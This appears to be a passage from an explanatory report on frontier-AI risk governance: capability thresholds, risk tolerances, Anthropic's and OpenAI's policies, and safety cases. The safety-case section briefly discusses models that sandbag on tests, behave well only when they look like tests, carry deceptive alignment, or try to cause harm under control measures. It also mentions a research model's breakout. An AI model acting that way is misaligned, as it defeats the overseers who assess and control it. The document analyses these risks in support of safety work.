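In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide, on similarly mixed evidence, whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold of giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it would require the company's ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons questions and stronger security for the model's weights.

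Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the weapons-related tests. Some outside red-teamers also reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was safely below it, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

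Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, or else to treat the model as having crossed it. The policy acknowledged that this might lead to stricter safeguards for a substantial period, even though no model had been shown to be close to the threshold.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for this choice. It wanted experience with the new protections before it was certain it needed them. It could remove them if later tests showed they were unnecessary, whereas releasing a dangerous model with too little protection would be harder to undo.

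The laboratory trial began about a month later and included Opus 4 among its models. Its results suggest that the model probably gave novices modest help, but they don't show that the precaution was a mistake. Anthropic had to decide without those results, and they would not have ruled out the danger anyway, because the plausible range extends to a 2.6-fold improvement.

### When "cannot rule out" is enough

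A precautionary decision can be reasonable even if the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. Let *p* be the probability that it has the capability, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *L* the loss they would avert if the capability is real. The safeguards are worth having when the expected loss averted is greater than the cost:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose *C* is $50 million and *L* is $5 billion. The cutoff is then a 1 percent probability that the model has the capability. If testers think the probability is 5 percent, safeguards avert an expected loss of $250 million for $50 million. At 0.2 percent, they would avert an expected loss of only $10 million, less than they cost, so the developer should treat the model as ordinary.

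*L* is much smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because most dangerous capabilities may never lead to one. Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion in damage, there is a 10 percent chance that someone would carry it out with an unprotected model, and safeguards would prevent half of such attacks:

$100 billion × 0.1 × 0.5 = $5 billion

Anthropic has not published a probability for its own rule. Publishing one would give "cannot rule out" a definite meaning, since nobody can rule anything out with complete certainty.

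### Whether the rule labels everything dangerous

Critics can object that a 1 percent threshold is so low that every capable model will exceed it. If so, the classification would be useless, and companies would pay for safeguards whatever their tests found.

Good tests can bring the probability below 1 percent, however. Suppose experts start with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is dangerous. Their test wrongly clears 5 percent of dangerous models and correctly clears 90 percent of harmless ones. If the test clears this model, the probability that it is dangerous falls to:

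(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.6 percent

The developer could then leave the extra safeguards off. But if weak elicitation caused the test to clear 30 percent of dangerous models, the probability would fall only to 3.6 percent, and the developer would have to keep the safeguards. Developers therefore benefit from better testing under this rule. At a 5 percent probability, a perfect test would save an average of $47.5 million in needless safeguards, enough to pay for a much larger trial than any described above.

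Under its cautious policy, Anthropic still applied different protections to different models. It found Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the weapons threshold to release with ordinary protections. It gave ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, whose weapons-related results were better than its predecessor's but not close to the threshold.

The line also rises with the cost of the response. If labeling a model dangerous meant withholding it, and the model was worth $2 billion to its users, the line would be at 40 percent instead of 1 percent for the same *L*.

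Filters can also hinder legitimate research, as biologists found in 2026 when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company worried that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. Suppose the original blocks cost users $200 million and the narrower ones $30 million. If either set would avert $5 billion in harm from a dangerous model, the probability of danger needed to justify the blocks would fall from 4 percent to 0.6 percent. More precise safeguards make it reasonable to protect more models, because mistakenly labeling a model dangerous does less harm.

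The objection holds when an assessor can choose *L* freely, because the assessor can then pick a value that justifies the decision they already favored. Putting the averted loss at $5 trillion, for example, moves the line to 0.001 percent. To clear a model at that level, the test in the example would have to miss fewer than 1 in 12,000 dangerous models, and nobody could demonstrate such accuracy. A developer can limit this problem by deriving *L* from a specific threat model, publishing the estimate and using it for every model with the same capability.

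### Judgments on known and novel weapons in 2026

By 2026 the threshold for known weapons no longer distinguished between Anthropic's strongest models. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed it, and in September it did the same for Claude Opus 5.5. It also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. This could mean that Anthropic is now cautious enough to treat nearly every model as having crossed the threshold, but the models had also improved a great deal since the laboratory trial. A new trial with current models would help show which explanation is right.

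The harder decisions concerned novel weapons, where a model crosses the threshold if it could stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in May, so comparisons with earlier models need some care. In September, it concluded with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either.

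An outside review by MCNAIR found that the judgment on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on evaluations that need human experts. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026. Relying heavily on experts makes sense for a threshold about replacing experts, but outsiders can't easily repeat such tests, and a different group of experts might reach a different verdict.

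Anthropic had faced a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on those assessments alone. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

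In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. In its August report, Anthropic also listed the possibility of sudden changes as models scale as a limitation of its case on misalignment.

The warning score described earlier was 13 points below the dangerous level, which is enough if scores rise by 8 points between rounds, but a model that jumped from 40 to 65 would pass both at once. Tests on the finished model might still detect the jump before release, provided they were not saturated, but that would be too late to strengthen security before training or to prevent harm during it. Developers can reduce this risk by testing partly trained versions more often and by keeping some tests that are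 far too hard for current models. They can also build the next level of safeguards before any model appears to need them, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

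## Deciding how much risk may remain at release

After classifying a system as dangerous, a developer has to decide whether anyone may use it. No safeguards are perfect, so the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable with all of them in place. A *ceiling* limits this remaining risk to a fixed amount, however useful the system is. A *risk-benefit* standard allows a risk that the benefits outweigh. A *marginal-risk* standard counts only the risk that a release adds to what other AI systems and tools already create.

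The choice of standard can decide whether a model is released. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would save 300 lives a year by speeding up medical research and cause 100 expected deaths a year through misuse. It would fail a standard that caps expected deaths at 10 a year but pass a risk-benefit standard that weighs all lives equally. It would also pass a marginal-risk standard if attackers could already get the same help from a competitor's model.

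### What the developers' wording leaves open

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a system at the High level. The phrase makes no allowance for benefits, so it works as a ceiling on risk, but the ceiling has no number. Although "minimize" suggests pushing the risk as low as possible, "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier. An outsider can't tell whether the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands could be as high as 1 in 100 or would have to be as low as 1 in a million.

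Anthropic recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, either by using a product or by stealing a model's weights. The recommendation sets a standard for both the evidence and the risk, but it doesn't define "significantly." If a model raised the chance of an attack from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, the chance would double but still be tiny. It is also unclear who decides whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments.

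Anthropic does not bind itself unconditionally to that recommendation. It uses a risk-benefit standard for its own decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. The policy does not define how much benefit would justify a given number of expected deaths. The people at risk may not be the people who benefit, since a pandemic would reach many who had never used the model. Anthropic also earns money from the benefits it weighs.

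Anthropic can also use marginal risk to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic has promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. Such an acknowledgment makes the reasoning easier to criticize but does not limit the total risk.

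### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have put numbers on words like "sufficiently." Under US Federal Aviation Administration rules, a failure that would cause an airliner to crash must be "extremely improbable," which the agency's guidance puts at about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Regulators worked backward to this figure. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures this serious, and divided the allowance equally among them:

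(1 / 1,000,000) × 0.1 / 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core, and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met these benchmarks would have about one damaged core a century and one large release every thousand years. The benchmarks support a broader goal from 1986 that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of sudden death from other accidents.

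Engineers check designs against such limits with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate the chance that each layer of protection fails, multiply the chances along each path to disaster, and add up the results. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main cooling system then fails 1 time in 100, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. The probability of core damage from this path is 1 in 10 million per year.

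### An illustrative calculation for AI misuse

A developer could assess misuse of an AI system in a similar way. Suppose, using invented figures, that people make 100 serious attempts a year to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the system and a 0.5 percent chance with a version that has no safeguards.

- Expected attacks without the model: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year
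- Expected attacks with the unguarded model: 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 a year
- Attacks the model adds: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year

If the tolerance is 0.01 added attacks a year, or one a century, the share of the uplift that safeguards must remove is:

1 − 0.01 / 0.4 = 97.5 percent

The answer looks precise, but it changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Attacks added without safeguards, per year | Uplift that safeguards must remove |
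|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 97.5% |
| 10 attempts a year | 0.04 | 75% |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 4 | 99.75% |
| 0.2% chance of success with the model | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2% chance of success with the model | 1.9 | 99.5% |
| Tolerance of 0.1 added attacks | 0.4 | 75% |
| Tolerance of 0.001 added attacks | 0.4 | 99.75% |
| 10 attempts and a 0.2% chance | 0.01 | None |
| 1,000 attempts and a 2% chance | 19 | 99.95% |

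Safeguards that remove 97.5 percent of the uplift let through ten times as much as those that remove 99.75 percent, so the differences are larger than the percentages make them look. More people might also attempt attacks because of the model. If attempts rose to 150 a year, the model without safeguards would add 0.65 attacks, and the safeguards would have to remove 98.5 percent of that increase.

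Real evidence on uplift is no more precise than this. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that multiplier applied to a whole attack, with 100 attempts and a 0.1 percent starting chance of success, safeguards would have to remove 75 percent of the uplift at the central estimate and 94 percent at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, no safeguards would be needed.

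Removing 97.5 percent of the uplift is also harder than building a filter that blocks 97.5 percent of dangerous requests, because attackers can keep trying. With 100 independent tries, an attacker would have a 92 percent chance of getting past the filter at least once. If every attacker were that persistent, and one success gave them all the help they needed, the model would still add about 0.37 attacks a year, which is 37 times the tolerance.

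Someone also has to choose the tolerance. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, a tolerance of 0.01 added attacks a year allows 100 expected deaths a year. If ten developers each used that tolerance, together they could add 0.1 attacks a year and double the original rate. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by setting a total acceptable risk and dividing it among possible failures. An AI regulator doing the same would have to divide the total among competing companies.

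### Whether AI developers should borrow these methods

A numerical estimate lets outsiders find the assumption they disagree with. If a company publishes an estimate of 100 attempts a year, an intelligence agency could tell it that the figure is wrong. A promise to minimize risk "sufficiently" is much harder to dispute. The calculation also shows which safeguards would help most, and it separates the factual question of how large the risk is from the value judgment of how much risk to accept. A legislature has a better claim to make that judgment than a company does.

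The main argument against borrowing these methods is that most mechanical failures are accidents, while attackers look for the weakest point and tell one another where it is. Two filters that each miss 5 percent of attacks would together miss 0.25 percent if their failures were independent. But a disguise that gets an attack past one filter may well get it past the other, in which case the second adds little protection.

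Nuclear engineers have had the same problem with shared causes. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at once. By the end of that year, accidents had badly damaged five reactor cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about one core for every 3,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, more than three times the American benchmark, though many of those reactors did not have to meet it.

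AI developers also have much less experience to learn from, because a frontier model may be out of date within months, while an aircraft type may fly for decades. OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

Waiting to see whether attacks occur would not help much either. In the example, the chance of ten years without an attack is 37 percent if no model is released and 33 percent if a released model just meets the tolerance. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguards were good enough. It would be evidence, though, against the unguarded model's figure of 0.5 attacks a year, because at that rate the chance of no attacks in ten years is less than 1 percent.

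These objections weaken any single estimate more than they weaken the method. A developer can publish a range for each input and check whether the release would be acceptable even at the pessimistic end. If not, it can change the inputs by restricting access. If checks on users cut the number of attempts with the model from 100 to 1, and nobody steals the weights, even an unguarded version would add only 0.004 attacks a year, which is below the tolerance.

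### Counting the risk from competitors' models

The example assumes that attackers have no other AI model to use. Suppose a competitor has already released an unguarded model that gives attackers a 0.4 percent chance of success. The new model would then add only 0.1 attacks a year, and its safeguards would have to remove 90 percent of the uplift. If the competitor's model already gave attackers a 0.5 percent chance, the new model would add nothing and would need no safeguards under a marginal-risk standard. The expected number of attacks would still be 0.5 a year, five times what it was before either release.

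One sensible argument for this standard is that filters on a new model will frustrate legitimate users and prevent few attacks if attackers can easily switch to an equally capable unguarded model. But two companies can each use the other's unguarded model as an excuse for their own. If one later withdraws its model or adds good filters, attackers can still use the other's. Anthropic's first policy did not allow this excuse for lowering a model's classification.

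OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The announcement is useful because it invites scrutiny, but being more protective than a competitor means little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. These conditions may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

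### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels." This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Stricter measures are now recommendations for the industry. These include Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND that is meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights.

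Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each participant acting alone has reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

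Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a careful developer's model adds 0.01 attacks a year and a careless developer's adds 0.4. If the careful developer paused, that would remove only 0.01 of the 0.41 total, and its customers might move to the careless one. This argument against pausing assumes that the company that continues is much safer than its rivals. But Anthropic's old commitment would have required a pause only when Anthropic could not make its own model safe enough. Its model might then be adding a large share of the risk, and pausing would do more good.

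However, companies face competitive pressure, and safeguards can slow them down. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by The Information, describes an internal OpenAI meeting that October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, favored international regulation but told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree.

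The old commitment may also have discouraged honest classification. Crossing a threshold could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes this as another of Anthropic's reasons for the change.

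### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general commitment with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do. Two of these commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
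| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

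These commitments don't cover a likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and its commitment to match its competitors applies only if all of them are safe, so it has not promised to delay. Neither promise of delay applies to a model that crosses only a threshold for biological weapons.

Anthropic can still choose to pause in other situations, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months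 apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will still give up some of its lead for safety. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, whereas its old commitment tied a pause to the state of its safeguards.

### The charge of broken promises

Critics complained that Anthropic had abandoned a promise as soon as it became inconvenient, or had made the promise sound firmer than it was. The text of the old policies gives more support to the second complaint. As Williams and Freund explain, a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to cases where any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

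Anthropic had therefore never promised to pause in all circumstances. But many people believed that it had, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct them. There is also some dispute about how strong the original commitment was. A commitment to pause is most valuable when competitors do not pause, because that is when keeping it is hardest. Anthropic withdrew its commitment before facing that situation, which gives outsiders a reason to trust its remaining promises less.

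Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought the company had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception when needed, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last because using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

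Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they value its new Risk Reports for covering some models that the company uses only internally. They remain concerned about enforcement, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must have outside reviewers examine its reports only in narrow circumstances. They also worry that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. They suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing for its safety goals and, if it believes the problem is collective, push harder for regulation.

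Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since made a broader case for staying at the frontier, arguing that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also argues that companies and governments should now slow AI development enough to manage it safely, and proposes legislation to help do that.

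In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that this pushes others to race too. He calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate," so he doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others without leading. That weakens the case for treating losing the lead as a safety problem in itself, though a company that fell far behind would probably have less influence.

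### OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks

If competition makes unilateral promises so hard to keep, an obvious remedy is for companies to accept the same limits. OpenAI proposed this on November 30, 2026. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

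OpenAI proposes that developers should accept "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost."

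OpenAI suggests comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Companies could calculate it cheaply if they agreed on the test text and the method.

But perplexity measures general ability, so it has some of the same weaknesses as training compute. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they know about viruses if one developer had removed virology papers from its training data. Reinforcement learning or new tools could also make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A shared limit based on perplexity would still need separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

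Constantin also notes that OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current proposal, because a movable limit with no starting value doesn't yet rule anything out. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could still become a constraint if someone other than the developer decided what counts as "sufficient."

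OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting that September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that slowing frontier development when necessary will require companies to act together and governments to change the companies' incentives. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body for frontier AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In October they still disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others.

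## Building the safety case for release

After choosing an acceptable level of residual risk, a developer has to show that its system meets that level. Test results alone can't show this, because somebody has to explain why a particular score, with particular safeguards, makes a release acceptable. A *safety case* sets out that explanation as an argument that other people can check.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Other industries adopted it after accidents led engineers to question their reliance on fixed design rules. A company could follow every rule and still overlook a danger that the rules' writers had not foreseen. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how AI developers could use the method.

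### The four parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- The *objective* is the requirement the system has to meet, such as a limit on the probability of a given harm.
- The *argument* breaks the objective into smaller claims and explains why they add up to it.
- The *evidence* is the set of test results, expert judgments and records that support those claims.
- The *scope* states the conditions under which the argument holds, including the model version, the safeguards, the users and the period of time.

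A sample safety case concerns a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million per year. The sample is only an illustration, offered without any claim that such a case would be sound.

An objective that strict is very hard to support, because the argument itself may be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake alone contributes:

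0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000 per year

This is 100 times the limit. Besides estimating the risk, the developer therefore has to say how confident it is in each claim, as the sample case requires.

Developers can easily leave the argument out of a safety case. A company might report only that its model stayed below a capability threshold in its own framework. Buhl and colleagues would also require the company to justify the threshold and explain why a model below it is safe enough for the planned release.

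### Why the developer has to prove safety

Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so gaps in the evidence count against release. If critics had to prove that the system was dangerous, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less. The developer also knows the most about the model and is best placed to run the missing tests.

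OpenAI accepted a burden of this kind after its research model broke out in July 2026, without first requiring proof that its next large training run would cause harm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company held back its largest planned run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding."

This burden has little effect if nobody can reject a weak case. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of a company write, review and stress-test each case, and that outsiders take part in the review.

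### Inability, safeguards and good behavior

In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried or a user asked it to. The evidence comes from capability tests with strong elicitation. The developer must also allow for improvements after release and have some reason to believe the model did not deliberately underperform. Inability arguments are the best established kind, and Buhl and colleagues note that developers' system cards arguably make them already.

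An inability argument fails once tests can no longer rule out the capability, which may be well before anyone proves that the model has it. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had to include filters and security in its grounds for release. The argument can also apply to only some of the dangers a model might pose. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known biological weapons, but judged that later models fell short of the threshold for novel ones. A safety case for such a model could use an inability argument for novel weapons and rely on safeguards for known ones.

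In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and argues that safeguards will prevent it. To address misuse, the developer needs evidence that its filters, account checks and security can withstand determined attackers. To address harmful action by the model itself, the developer assumes that the model will try to cause harm and shows that isolation and oversight would stop it. The developer does not need to know the model's intentions, but it needs to test the safeguards against an opponent as capable as the one they will face in use. Evidence that safeguards contained one model may not apply to a stronger successor.

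The third option is a *trustworthiness* argument, in which the developer claims that the model could cause harm but reliably would not. Good behavior in ordinary tests is weak evidence for this, because a model might behave well only when its inputs look like a test. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need evidence from the training process and the model's internal workings. An attacker could get help even from an otherwise trustworthy model by disguising a request convincingly, so the developer may still need safeguards against misuse.

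Buhl and colleagues also describe *deference*, in which the safety case relies on other AI systems' judgments that the model is safe. Someone would first have to show that those systems can be trusted, which raises the same problem.

### A case for a biology-capable model

Suppose a developer has a model that can help a novice make and spread a known pathogen. The developer wants to offer it to the public from its own servers for six months, with filters on biology questions, and to give a few vetted laboratories unfiltered access. The developer can't argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, so its safety case relies mainly on safeguards.

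As in the earlier calculation, assume that the unguarded model would add 0.4 mass-casualty attacks a year, from 100 serious attempts, and that the tolerance is 0.01 a year. The top claim is that this release will add fewer than 0.01 attacks a year. The developer identifies four ways the model could contribute to an attack and makes a claim about each.

| Sub-claim | Attacks added per year | Evidence |
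|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop 99 percent of attackers who use public access | 0.004 | Red-team attacks on the filters and account monitoring |
| Vetted laboratories produce at most one serious attempt every five years | 0.0008 | Identity checks, contracts and records of past misuse |
| The chance that someone steals the weights is at most 0.5 percent a year | 0.002 | Simulated break-ins and an outside security audit |
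| The model is very unlikely to carry out an attack by itself | 0.001 | No connection to laboratory equipment, tests of its behavior and expert judgment |
| **Total** | **0.0078** | Expert review of whether the list of routes is complete |

The figure for theft assumes that every attacker would get a stolen copy, so 0.5 percent of 0.4 gives 0.002.

The claim about public access depends on two smaller claims. Filters stop 90 percent of attackers, including persistent ones, and monitoring catches 90 percent of the rest before they learn enough to be dangerous:

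0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004

This multiplication is valid only if monitoring catches 90 percent of the attackers *who have already beaten the filters*. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the disguise that works on the filters usually works on the monitoring too, and that monitoring catches only 20 percent of these attackers:

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.032

The total rises to about 0.036 attacks a year, more than three times the tolerance, so the top claim fails. The filters work exactly as well as the developer reported, and nobody has found fault with the other three sub-claims. But the release would exceed the tolerance even if those three routes added no risk.

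An error in a shared assumption can affect several sub-claims at once. If there were 200 serious attempts a year instead of 100, public access and theft would each add twice as much to the total. The total would rise from 0.0078 to about 0.014, even if every safeguard worked as claimed.

The developer could respond to the failure by improving its monitoring and testing it again. It could also limit the release to the vetted laboratories, which would reduce the total to 0.0038, and this narrower case would succeed.

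### Rebuttals and expiry

Safety engineers call a fact that undermines a claim a *defeater*. The reviewer's discovery about disguises is one example. Another would be that none of the red-teamers knew enough virology to recognize useful help. This would cast doubt on the 90 percent figure for the filters without proving it wrong. The developer could answer it by hiring virologists and repeating the test. If the developer can't answer a defeater, it should lower its confidence in the claim and record the doubt in the safety case, where the people who approve the release can see it.

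A safety case must also state when it stops being valid. The sample case from Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for gains from additional training "using over 10% of pre-training compute." Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

The biology case would expire after six months, or earlier if the developer:

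- connected the model to laboratory equipment or let users fine-tune it;
- opened unfiltered access to many more laboratories;
- learned of a new way around the filters that its tests had not covered;
- found that the weights, or a large part of them, had leaked.

After release, the developer should keep measuring the quantities the safety case depends on. If the case assumes that monitoring catches 90 percent of attackers who beat the filters, new red-team exercises should check that figure, and a drop should lead to a review. Deciding in advance who will restrict access and how quickly also helps, because revising the safety case does not protect anyone while the model is still running.

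Expiry dates don't work for downloadable weights, because people will keep using their copies after the developer withdraws its safety case.

### What frontier AI cases lack

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance and law, argue that most work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the name of the method but omits much of its substance. They mainly object that the cases focus on the moment of deployment. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want developers to build the case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system.

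They also find weaknesses in how the cases identify hazards. A model with a badly specified goal might cause small harms in some settings and enormous ones in others. If a case covers only catastrophes, it is unclear when the bad goal becomes a hazard the developer must address, or who decides. Some cases also cite evidence for a claim without explaining how it supports the claim. Their example is a published template that places test evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

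One outline safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to strategies and evidence. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below lists two hazardous events: deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must give evidence of the controls it used during development, at deployment and afterward.

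For weapons, the developer would first identify where the capability comes from. It comes partly from the training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, acknowledge that this training is imperfect, and add further protection. Finally, a *risk owner*, the person or body responsible for the risk, would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further.

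By this standard, the biology case above is incomplete because it starts with a finished model and doesn't explain why the developer let that model learn to help with pathogens. British safety law often requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable," meaning until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the developer could have cheaply removed the dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data but didn't, it would fail this test even with a total below 0.01.

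The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate how a wing will behave from its design, while AI developers can't predict most of a model's abilities from their training decisions. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. Evidence from development can reveal avoidable risks and explain test results, but developers will still depend heavily on testing the finished model.

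### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

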